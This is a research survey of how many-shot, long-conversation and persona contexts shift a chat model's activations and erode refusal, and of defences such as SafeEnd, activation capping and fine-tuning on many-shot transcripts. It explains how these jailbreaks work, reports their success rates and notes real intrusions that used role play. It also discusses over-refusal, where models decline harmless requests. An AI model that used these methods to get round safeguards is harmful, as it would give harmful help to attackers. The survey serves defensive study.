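# Training language models to keep refusing in long, many-shot and persona-laden contexts

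## Refusal training and the problem of changed contexts

Refusal training teaches a chat model, which is a language model adapted for conversation, to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. Most chat models refuse a plainly harmful request when a user makes it on its own. They may comply with the same request, worded identically, when it comes after dozens of example dialogues, late in a long conversation, or together with an instruction to play a character.

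*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites two real-world intrusion campaigns, one in 2025 and one against Mexican government agencies in early 2026, in which attackers used role play or persistent reframing to get past the safeguards of commercial models. Researchers have proposed countering such attacks by fine-tuning models on transcripts of them, adding many different personas to the safety data, or disturbing the model's internal computation during refusal training. The hard question for each method is how well refusal generalizes to contexts absent from the training data.

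### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one using the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens given all the tokens before it. Training on large amounts of text gives it fluency and knowledge but no settled habit of refusing. That habit comes from later training on conversations in a fixed format, in which marker tokens separate three roles: a system message with standing instructions, the user's messages, and the assistant's replies. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what a model learns from each role: system text is authoritative, user text may contain anything, and assistant text is the part that training shapes. But the model still receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens, and its next reply depends on the whole sequence, including earlier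 text that merely looks like the assistant's.

The simplest way to build refusal is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect pairs of a request $x$ and a good reply $y$, where the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal, and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to make that reply more probable. They minimise the negative log-likelihood of the reply,

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

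where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the reply, given the request and the reply so far.

Preference optimization adds a bad example. Each request comes with a preferred reply $y_w$, here a refusal, and a rejected reply $y_l$, here a compliant one. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, use the best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one such pair is

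$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant reply, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference model.

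In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes having Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer each harmful prompt eight times, then discarding prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since those offer no contrast to learn from. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and also rewards helpfulness, so the model can give a partial, safe answer to a borderline question instead of a flat refusal. Counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" would misjudge a model that has learned to reply this way, so many studies have a second model judge whether a reply is harmful, and report the share of attempts that produced harmful output as the attack success rate (ASR).

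Most of the material for this training is short. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the 400 direct requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, average 18 tokens. The harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak test set, which wrap a request in a misleading frame, average 142. The training set for *TRACE* (2026), a defence meant for multi-turn conversations, consists entirely of single exchanges, 400 in all, and the preferred replies have a median length of 14 words. For comparison, the 49 example dialogues that Ackerman and Panickssery could reliably fit into one prompt filled an 8,192-token window.

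Safety examples can also be a small share of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full training recipe for the Allen Institute for AI's open model. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts fall under "safety", as do about 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts in the preference stage. The reinforcement learning stage covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category.

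Models that learn to refuse in single exchanges do not reliably refuse when the format changes. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text and had been trained only on single exchanges. One, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.2 for safety in single exchanges and 26.9 in multi-turn conversations. Another's score fell from 73.5 to 23.8.

### Three kinds of context shift

A context shift changes what surrounds a request (the length of the context, the earlier turns, the examples or the assigned character) without changing the request itself. Long contexts, many-shot prompts and personas all have everyday, harmless forms.

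Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Given only the word "cheese", a chat model will probably describe cheese or ask what the user wants. After thirty English words, each followed by its French translation, it will answer "fromage" without being told to translate. Each example pair is a shot. A many-shot jailbreak exploits the same ability with a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request.

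In a long conversation, earlier turns affect how the model interprets later ones. Suppose a user has spent forty turns converting recipes to metric units and then asks, "Is 200 too hot for bread?" The model will take the figure as Celsius, whereas without the earlier turns it would have to guess. A multi-turn attack uses earlier turns to approach harmful output gradually. The definition of a context shift fits this case less well, because the attacker may spread the harm over several requests, and the last request may look milder than the attacker's goal.

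A persona prompt, which instructs a model to speak as a particular character, can change the context in a single sentence. A model told to speak as an old sea captain will explain the tides in different words but, ideally, with the same facts.

None of this sensitivity is a fault in itself. A model that ignored its context could not translate from examples, follow a conversation or play a part, so the goal of training has to be narrower than making context irrelevant. Li and colleagues state one for characters, under the name "structural separation hypothesis". For every harmful request $q$ and every persona $p$, an ideal model would satisfy

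$$\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q).$$

A persona may change how the model talks, but it should not change the probability of a safe reply. Extending this rule to conversations takes care, because earlier turns can rightly make a model more cautious. For example, a question about when a neighbour leaves for work is innocent on its own, but concerning after the user has spent ten turns describing a grudge against that neighbour. The probability of a safe reply should therefore stay constant only for requests that are harmful on their own.

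### Activations and the refusal region

As a model processes text, it computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. That vector is the token's activation. In a transformer, the architecture of the models discussed here, the activation is usually the state of the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}) + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

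The attention term depends on the current token $i$ and all earlier tokens. The MLP term, a small network, processes token $i$ alone, after the attention term has been added ($\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$). Attention is therefore how examples, earlier turns or a persona prompt can change the activation at the end of a request, just before the model begins its reply.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at each layer and at several token positions, and kept the most effective of the resulting directions. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the activations' component along this refusal direction made the models comply with harmful requests they had refused. Adding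 the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous.

These experiments suggest that a model refuses a harmful request when its activation lies within a particular set of states, the refusal region. A direct request puts the activation inside this region, and a context shift succeeds as an attack if it moves the activation out. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found this movement in four kinds of attack that rewrite a request or add text to it. On average, successful attacks shifted the activation towards the harmless side of the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, attack success dropped sharply, which is good evidence that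 the shift caused the compliance.

However, a single direction describes the region too simply. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering refusals on grounds of safety, missing information and the limits of what a model can do. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. So the region's boundary probably has a complicated shape, even though one crude push can move almost any request across it. That push is also the easiest thing for the model to learn in training, and it brings over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

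### Patching or enlarging: four tests

When a developer trains a model on a kind of attack and the attack stops working, the training may have patched the model, so that it refuses only in contexts like those it trained on. The training may instead have enlarged the refusal region, so that the model refuses in a wider range of contexts. Four tests distinguish these outcomes.

- Greater strength: the model faces the same kind of shift, but more of it. If training contained at most 50 shots, the test uses 200; if it contained five-turn conversations, the test runs to thirty turns.
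- Held-out shifts: the model faces a kind of shift that was absent from training, such as an assigned character after training on many-shot prompts.
- Adaptive attack: an attacker searches for prompts that work against the trained model itself, instead of replaying prompts that worked on its predecessor.
- Harmless requests: in all these contexts, the model still answers what it should answer.

The held-out test is easy to weaken by choosing test contexts that are too similar to the training ones. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) train models on prompts with biographical facts about one historical figure and test them on 43 other figures and characters. Success would show that the training carries over to other characters, but not whether it carries over to long conversations. They also train on one type of threat and measure the effect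 on others, which is closer to what the test requires.

Adaptive attacks matter because a fixed set of prompts becomes a less reliable test after a model is retrained. The prompts worked on the old model, but the new one may resist them only because it was trained on similar prompts. Li and colleagues train the model against an attacker that develops new personas in every round to target the model's current version. A fair final test would let an attacker search for new attacks after the last round.

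Without the requirement on harmless requests, a model could pass the other three tests by refusing everything. The safety results in *Olmo 3* show something close to this in the open model K2-V2, which refuses 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but answers only 5.7% of the harmless prompts written in the same jailbreak-like style. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions that are short and plainly worded, it scores 87.9%, which is possible only if it answers more than three quarters of the safe ones. A developer who checked over-refusal only on plain questions would have thought the model fairly well behaved, so the harmless requests have to come in the same contexts as the harmful ones.

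Ordinary refusal training can also make a model refuse plain, harmless questions. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples, a fifth of them safety prompts, attack success on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. Training can leave both rates low, however. Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on safety examples that included written reasoning, ended with 7.9% attack success and 0.8% over-refusal. To guard against the trade-off, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, rank versions of a model by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, which drops to zero if either one does.

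### Two ways for training to succeed

A model can pass these four behavioural tests for different internal reasons. Let $h(q)$ be the activation that a harmful request $q$ produces alone, $h(c, q)$ the activation it produces in context $c$, and $\Delta = h(c, q) - h(q)$ the displacement. Training can shrink $\Delta$ so that the context no longer moves the activation out of the refusal region, or it can leave $\Delta$ unchanged and move the region's boundary so that the displaced activation still leads to refusal. Only moving the boundary literally enlarges the region.

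An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between preventing displacement and moving the boundary. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 5. A harmful request scores 8 alone but 3 after many examples, so the model complies. Preventing displacement would raise the score from 3 back towards 8. Moving the boundary could mean lowering the threshold to 2, but then the model would also refuse a harmless question that scores 4. To avoid refusing harmless questions, training has to move the boundary selectively, by teaching the model to use evidence of harm that lies outside this one direction.

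Irpan and colleagues' activation consistency training targets displacement. It penalises the squared distance between the activations for a prompt with a misleading wrapper and those for the same prompt without it, over the final tokens that the two prompts share. Yu and colleagues target the boundary. During training, they remove the refusal direction's usual signal from harmful requests and still require a refusal, so the model has to detect the harm by other means. Fine-tuning on outputs alone rewards the right reply without specifying how the model should produce it internally, and both Irpan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues report that it results in a different mechanism from training on activations.

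The two routes should fail in different cases. If a model has learned to cancel the effect of one kind of context, a new kind could still displace the activation. Moving the boundary should help against any context that pushes the activation the same way, whatever its text, but the model may then refuse harmless requests near the old boundary. Measuring $\Delta$ within the original model and again within the trained one can show which route a method took. If the displacement has shrunk, training has reduced the context's effect. If it is as large as before and the model still refuses, the boundary has moved. Interpreting either result depends on knowing how far, and in which direction, long, many-shot and persona contexts move the activation in a model without this training.

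## How long, many-shot and persona contexts move a model's activations

Many-shot prompts show most clearly how context moves the activations of a harmful request. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful example dialogues before the same harmful request and recorded the activation of the prompt's last token each time. They tested two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They computed the first two components from harmful and harmless prompts without examples, so the resulting plane roughly separates harmful from harmless. Then they projected the many-shot activations onto it.

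With one shot, the activations clustered on the harmful side, and the models refused. With 16 shots, the activations formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, with those for 2, 4 and 8 shots in order between the two. Yu and colleagues had already found that other kinds of attack shifted activations towards the harmless side. The many-shot result adds that more examples moved the activations further, along a nearly straight path.

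### Many-shot prompts as implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by treating the prompt as a small training set. If an attacker fine-tuned the model on the harmful dialogues in the prompt, each one would change the weights slightly and make harmful replies more likely. They claim that including the dialogues in the prompt has nearly the same effect for as long as they remain there.

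The argument starts from a piece of algebra. Let $A$ be the attention output for the request alone, $A + \Delta A$ the output once the examples are present, and $W$ the weight matrix that multiplies it in the MLP. In its simplest form, the algebra is

$$W(A+\Delta A) = \left(W + \frac{(W\,\Delta A)\,A^{\top}}{\lVert A\rVert^2}\right)A.$$

The layer produces the same result as it would if the examples were absent and its weights had been changed by the second term in the brackets. This equation holds for any context, whether a recipe or a harmful dialogue, so it does not show that the apparent weight change resembles training on harmful replies.

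For that, Chen and colleagues model the examples as one gradient step of size $\eta$ on their average loss, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful replies. Let $\bar{g}$ be the gradient of that average loss, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the activation for request $x$ when the weights change slightly. A first-order approximation of the displacement is then

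$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\, J(x)\,\bar{g}.$$

In words, the activation moves the way it would move if someone fine-tuned the model on the examples.

This analogy is useful, but the paper overstates it by calling the result a proof. The derivation assumes that reading the examples amounts to a gradient step, then calculates the effect of that step. It also requires the step to be small, but the observed drift is large enough to cross from one cluster to the other. Because $\bar{g}$ is an average over the examples, sixteen similar examples give about the same displacement as one, unless $\eta$ grows with the number of examples. The dose effect, the most striking feature of the plot, therefore does not follow from the formula. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the same dialogues and check whether its activations move in the same direction.

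### A remedy with one demonstration

If harmful examples act like training steps in one direction, an example of refusal might act like a step in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example after the user's request, consisting of another harmful question and a refusal. The developer adds it to every prompt at inference time, without changing the model's weights.

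The success rate of 32-shot attacks on HarmBench requests fell from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama and from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen. The same example also cut the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that gradually escalates a conversation, from 77.0% to 0% against Llama. Llama's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its scores on two long-document benchmarks fell by less than half a point.

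The shot counts given for the undefended rates differ between sections. The main results list 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen, both at 32 shots. In the discussion of longer prompts, Llama's 63.5% is at 64 shots, and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The reduction is large either way, because the defended rates stay near 4% up to 256 shots.

Its cause is less certain. Chen and colleagues describe the request's total displacement as a sum, $\Delta Z_{\text{harm}} + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}$, in which the refusal example moves the request back to the harmful side. This cannot be literally true. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request cannot change the request's activations, only the state from which the model begins its reply.

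The effect of placement also fits poorly with a simple sum, which has no term for position. Attack success against Llama was still 58.0% with the refusal example at the start of the context, but 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% with it at the end. A simpler explanation is that the most recent exchange strongly affects the next reply, and when the example is at the end, that exchange is a refusal. The drift plot covers only prompts without the refusal example, so it cannot show whether the final activation returned to where it started.

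### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest measurements of how persona prompts move a model's activations. It maps the characters a model can play and locates the default Assistant among them. The study used three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan.

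The researchers combined five system prompts for each role with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model rated how fully each answer adopted the role, and the researchers dropped the answers that did not adopt it. For each role, they averaged the residual-stream activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining answers to get a single vector. They got a vector for the default Assistant from another 1,200 answers, which the model gave with either no role or an instruction to behave normally.

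PCA on the role vectors produced a first component that looked much the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts lay towards one end, evaluators and consultants towards the other, and the default Assistant lay almost at the extreme. On the other leading components it was well inside the range. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default vector and the average of the roles that the model had fully adopted:

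$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_r,$$

where $R$ is the set of those roles and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_r$ is the average activation for role $r$. They recommend this over the first principal component because another model's largest source of variation might be something else. In these three models the two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

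*The Assistant Axis*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested how personas affect safety using 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, taken from an existing set of jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. The personas were characters likely to go along with the request. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the same kind of question with no persona. The paper concludes that training ties a model only loosely to its default character.

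### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the model in place while it runs. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor $\tau$ on the activation's component along the axis and lifts any activation that falls below it:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min\left(\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0\right).$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$ is the dot product, and $\mathbf{v}$ has to have length 1 for the result to land exactly on the floor.

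In a two-dimensional example, the activation is $\mathbf{h} = (1, 3)$, the axis is $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the floor is 5. The component along the axis is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3$, which is 2 below the floor. The formula adds $2\mathbf{v} = (1.2, 1.6)$, so the new activation is $(2.2, 4.6)$ and its component along the axis is 5. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis does not change. If the component had been 7, the minimum in the formula would have been 0 and the activation would have stayed the same. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector whether or not the model has drifted.

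The researchers had to cap several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the network. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which was also close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. With these settings, harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall.

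The 60% reduction is relative, so if it applied across the range of undefended rates, roughly 26% to 35% of replies would still be harmful, far above the rate without a persona. The figure also comes from the best combination in a search over layers and floors, and the researchers checked that setting further only on individual conversations. So the axis accounts for a good part of a persona prompt's effect on safety, but a model held at its usual place on the axis still gives many harmful replies. Capping, like SafeEnd, leaves the weights unchanged, although a developer could also use the axis in training by teaching the model to withstand pushes along it.

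### Does drift build up over a conversation?

Some of Lu and colleagues' data fit what "drift" suggests, a model that moves a little further from the Assistant with every turn. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The target models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help. They moved far from it during therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, though no one was trying to jailbreak them.

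In a regression on 15,000 user messages, Lu and colleagues could predict much of the model's position on the axis in its next reply from the content of the latest message alone, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.53 to 0.77. For the change in position since the previous reply, $R^2$ was only 0.10. The model therefore seems to take up a position that suits the message it has just received, rather than moving one step further out with every emotional message. If it moved in such steps, the content of a message should predict the size of the step. The average trajectory can still slope downwards because the conversation grows more intense.

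One of their case studies shows how quickly the position can recover. The user's first message cast Qwen as an information broker involved in insider trading, and the model's projection dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the Assistant range. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with the earlier harmful requests every time.

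The regression cannot fully separate a message's effect from that of its history, since users write each message in response to what came before. Separating them requires putting the same message after different histories, as Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *CONTEXTECHO*. They took a real coding session of 1,242 user turns, copied the context at 12 points and asked each copy the same short questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded each copy afterwards so that no question could influence the next. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to an assistant's usual impersonal manner. The drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

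Of 23 models from ten organizations, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 on this scale. The drift mostly appeared early and then stayed level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first step of the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but one of 0.68 by step 25. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards.

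Length was not the cause, because filler of the same length did not have the same effect. The particular history was not the cause either, since shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real one. Many-shot drift, by contrast, grows from 1 shot to 16, possibly because each shot adds another example of one specific behaviour, whereas the first few exchanges of a coding session are enough to set its tone.

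The size of the drift depends heavily on which judge measures it. For Claude Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions, the main judge's average was 0.165, but averages from five different judges ranged from -0.116 to 0.166. When Ding and colleagues pooled the main judge with a GPT judge, the result was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked, and all of them placed Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among the models the researchers added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted the most, by 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 drifted by 0.16 and GPT-6 by only 0.01.

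These figures also describe the model's manner rather than its safety. A model that names Python as its favourite language has dropped its usual disclaimer about having no preferences, but that does not make it more willing to write malware.

In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, a short inserted exchange restored the model's usual manner, raising the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. The exchange was about 78 tokens long, told the model that it was an AI without preferences, and showed it a terse answer. Exchanges of the same shape about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised the score to around 2, so part of the recovery came simply from having a brief, orderly exchange near the end of the context. This result and SafeEnd's both suggest that a few recent lines can outweigh a very long earlier context.

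### The Assistant region and the refusal region

Steering experiments by Lu and colleagues show that a model's Assistant region differs from the region where it refuses harmful requests, so a developer can't protect refusal simply by keeping the model in character. When they added the Assistant direction to the activations during persona jailbreaks, harmful replies became much rarer, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some of the models. Usually the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Llama, playing an extremist asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, went from recommending vandalism to recommending boycotts. By contrast, pushing a model along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, makes it decline even a question about yoga.

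A refusal and a harmless redirection both count as failed attacks, so the attack success rate doesn't show which one occurred. A defence can therefore lower that rate by restoring the Assistant's character without enlarging the refusal region.

Distance from the Assistant also only partly predicts harm. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models one of the 275 roles and an innocent first question, measured the model's position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question in the second turn. Ten first questions for each role and 440 harmful follow-ups gave over a million combinations. The correlation between the first-turn position and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, the angel and demon roles are at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon role produces more harmful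 replies.

In this experiment, activations near the Assistant very rarely preceded a harmful reply, so closeness to the Assistant predicted safety much more reliably than distance from it predicted harm. That may not hold for other context shifts. In a many-shot jailbreak, the invented exchanges show an assistant complying, so the model could keep acting as an assistant, and stay in the Assistant region, while leaving the refusal region. Projecting the same many-shot activations onto the Assistant and refusal directions would show whether this happens.

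The axis probably also forms earlier in training than refusal does. When Lu and colleagues ran the role-playing answers through the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, the first principal component was nearly the same as in the chat version, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. Chat training seems to place the model at one end of a range of characters it had already learned from ordinary text, but the model still has to be taught when to refuse.

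Ding and colleagues also found that returning a model's activations to their old position on an axis can fail to restore its behaviour. After a long coding session, they steered Qwen 3 32B along the published Assistant Axis until its projection had recovered. Ratings of the manner of its answers did not recover and, if anything, got slightly worse. The researchers tried only one layer and did not check whether the steering had made the text less fluent, so the result does not contradict the success of capping against jailbreaks.

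### Caps and axes in other languages

Lu and colleagues computed their axis and their caps from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Changing the language tests whether a safeguard tuned on one kind of text works on another, though it is not strictly a context shift because it also changes the wording of the request.

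The cosine similarity between another language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains little of this variation, since two independent runs in English had a similarity of 0.969 and two in Swahili had 0.886. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite having plenty of text.

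The floor transferred to other languages less well than the direction did. On the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, the model's default state was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. An English cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages, most strongly in the ones with the least text. Yoo and colleagues inferred this from the projections and did not run the model with the cap, so its effect on the model's answers is unknown.

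Steering along the English axis, by contrast, still worked. When the researchers combined harmful requests with a persona prompt in nine languages, the model clearly gave harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and at that strength the English axis did about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the Assistant made the model more harmful, and each language's own axis had a larger effect than the English one, by an average of 2.1 percentage points. These differences are small for axes that look so dissimilar, which suggests that the part of the direction they share produces most of the effect. The study used machine translation and model judges in every language, and no native speakers checked the translations or the judgments.

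Refusal may carry over between languages better than the Assistant character does. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work that found refusal directions roughly parallel in 14 languages, but also a study in which the English refusal signal was weak in four African languages.

### What two-dimensional projections cannot show

Chen and colleagues' plot reduces activations with thousands of dimensions to two, so it can leave out a lot, even though seeing the points cross from one side to the other is persuasive. Lu and colleagues, for example, needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to capture 70% of the variation among role vectors. Even the whole space of persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat.

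PCA also ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by how much they affect the reply, so a small movement in a direction outside the plot could decide whether the model refuses. A line that separates two clusters in the plot may not be the boundary the model uses.

Another limitation is that Chen and colleagues fitted their plane to prompts without examples. A 16-shot prompt differs from those in length, format and harmfulness, and any of these differences could move its activation across the plane. Harmless examples of the same length would be a good control. If they moved the harmful request just as far and the model still refused, crossing the plane could not be what makes the model comply. It would also help to measure drift and attack success on the same prompts. The drift plot covers 1 to 16 shots, while the main tests of attack success cover 32 to 256, so readers cannot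 check whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones the model answered.

Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence than plotting them. Yu and colleagues reset the component along the refusal direction and saw attacks fail, and capping does something similar for the Assistant Axis. Another safeguard is to measure the displacement in the full space before projecting it. For a displacement $\Delta$ and a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of length 1, the share of the squared displacement that lies along that direction is

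$$\frac{(\Delta \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a context moves an activation by $(-3, 0, 4)$ and the plot shows only the first two coordinates. The activation appears to move 3 units but actually moves 5, so the visible direction accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the squared displacement. If training then cancelled the visible part, the activation would appear to be back where it began but would still be 4 units away in the full space.

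## Fine-tuning on many-shot transcripts

Chen and colleagues plotted a model's activations and found that each increase in the number of shots moved a harmful request further from the states in which the model refuses. A model that refuses at 10 shots may therefore comply at 100, which an attack success rate measured at only one length would miss. Researchers who train models against many-shot jailbreaks therefore also measure how quickly the probability of a harmful answer rises with the number of shots.

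### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues introduced this way of measuring in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Working mainly with Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, they placed up to several hundred invented exchanges, or "shots", before a final request. On several tasks the attack never worked with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256. They also recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a given harmful answer at each number of shots, because the NLL can change while the model still refuses almost every time.

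On every task they tried, the average NLL after $n$ shots followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast the NLL falls as shots are added, and $K$ is a floor that it approaches but never crosses. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line,

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n,$$

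with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$. Training can raise the line, flatten it, or do both.

Suppose the attack starts to work once the NLL drops below some threshold $\tau$. With $K = 0$, that happens at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With invented values of $C = 8$, $\tau = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attack needs $4^2 = 16$ shots. If training doubles $C$, the attack needs $8^2 = 64$. Each further doubling of $C$ quadruples the number of shots required, but $n^*$ stays finite, so an attacker with enough room in the prompt still succeeds. Adding shots stops helping only when $\alpha$ reaches zero.

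A higher intercept can still help, because the number of shots an attack needs grows exponentially with the intercept. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a deployed model with a short context window. But they object that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak, which made the attack work with fewer shots in their tests.

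The claim that enough shots always succeed also depends on the floor, $K$. If $K$ were above $\tau$, the NLL would level off before the attack began to work, whatever the slope. Anil and colleagues name raising $K$ as an alternative to flattening the slope, but they saw no significant change in $K$ during training.

### Training that raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues first measured the power law at several points during ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose during training, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but the exponent did not fall.

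They then used supervised fine-tuning on good replies to many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots, and tested the result on prompts of up to 30. The intercept rose again and the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family had the same effect when they replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. Making these prompts as much as half of the training mix made no qualitative difference. Both methods made attacks of a given length less dangerous but didn't change how much the attacker gained from adding more shots, so they only postponed failure to longer prompts.

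There are reasons to expect the slope to be hard to change. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions from examples. If the same mechanism learns both harmful and harmless patterns, training it away would also remove a useful ability. Larger models also had steeper slopes on many tasks, since they learn faster from examples of any kind.

Changes to the prompt helped more than the training did, at least at one attack length. On a set of requests involving deception, a 205-shot attack succeeded 61% of the time. Refusal examples placed before the prompt reduced this only to 54%, which fits Chen and colleagues' later finding that a refusal example works when it comes last. A warning before and after the prompt cut the rate to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affects harmless requests.

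### A Bayesian reading of the same curves

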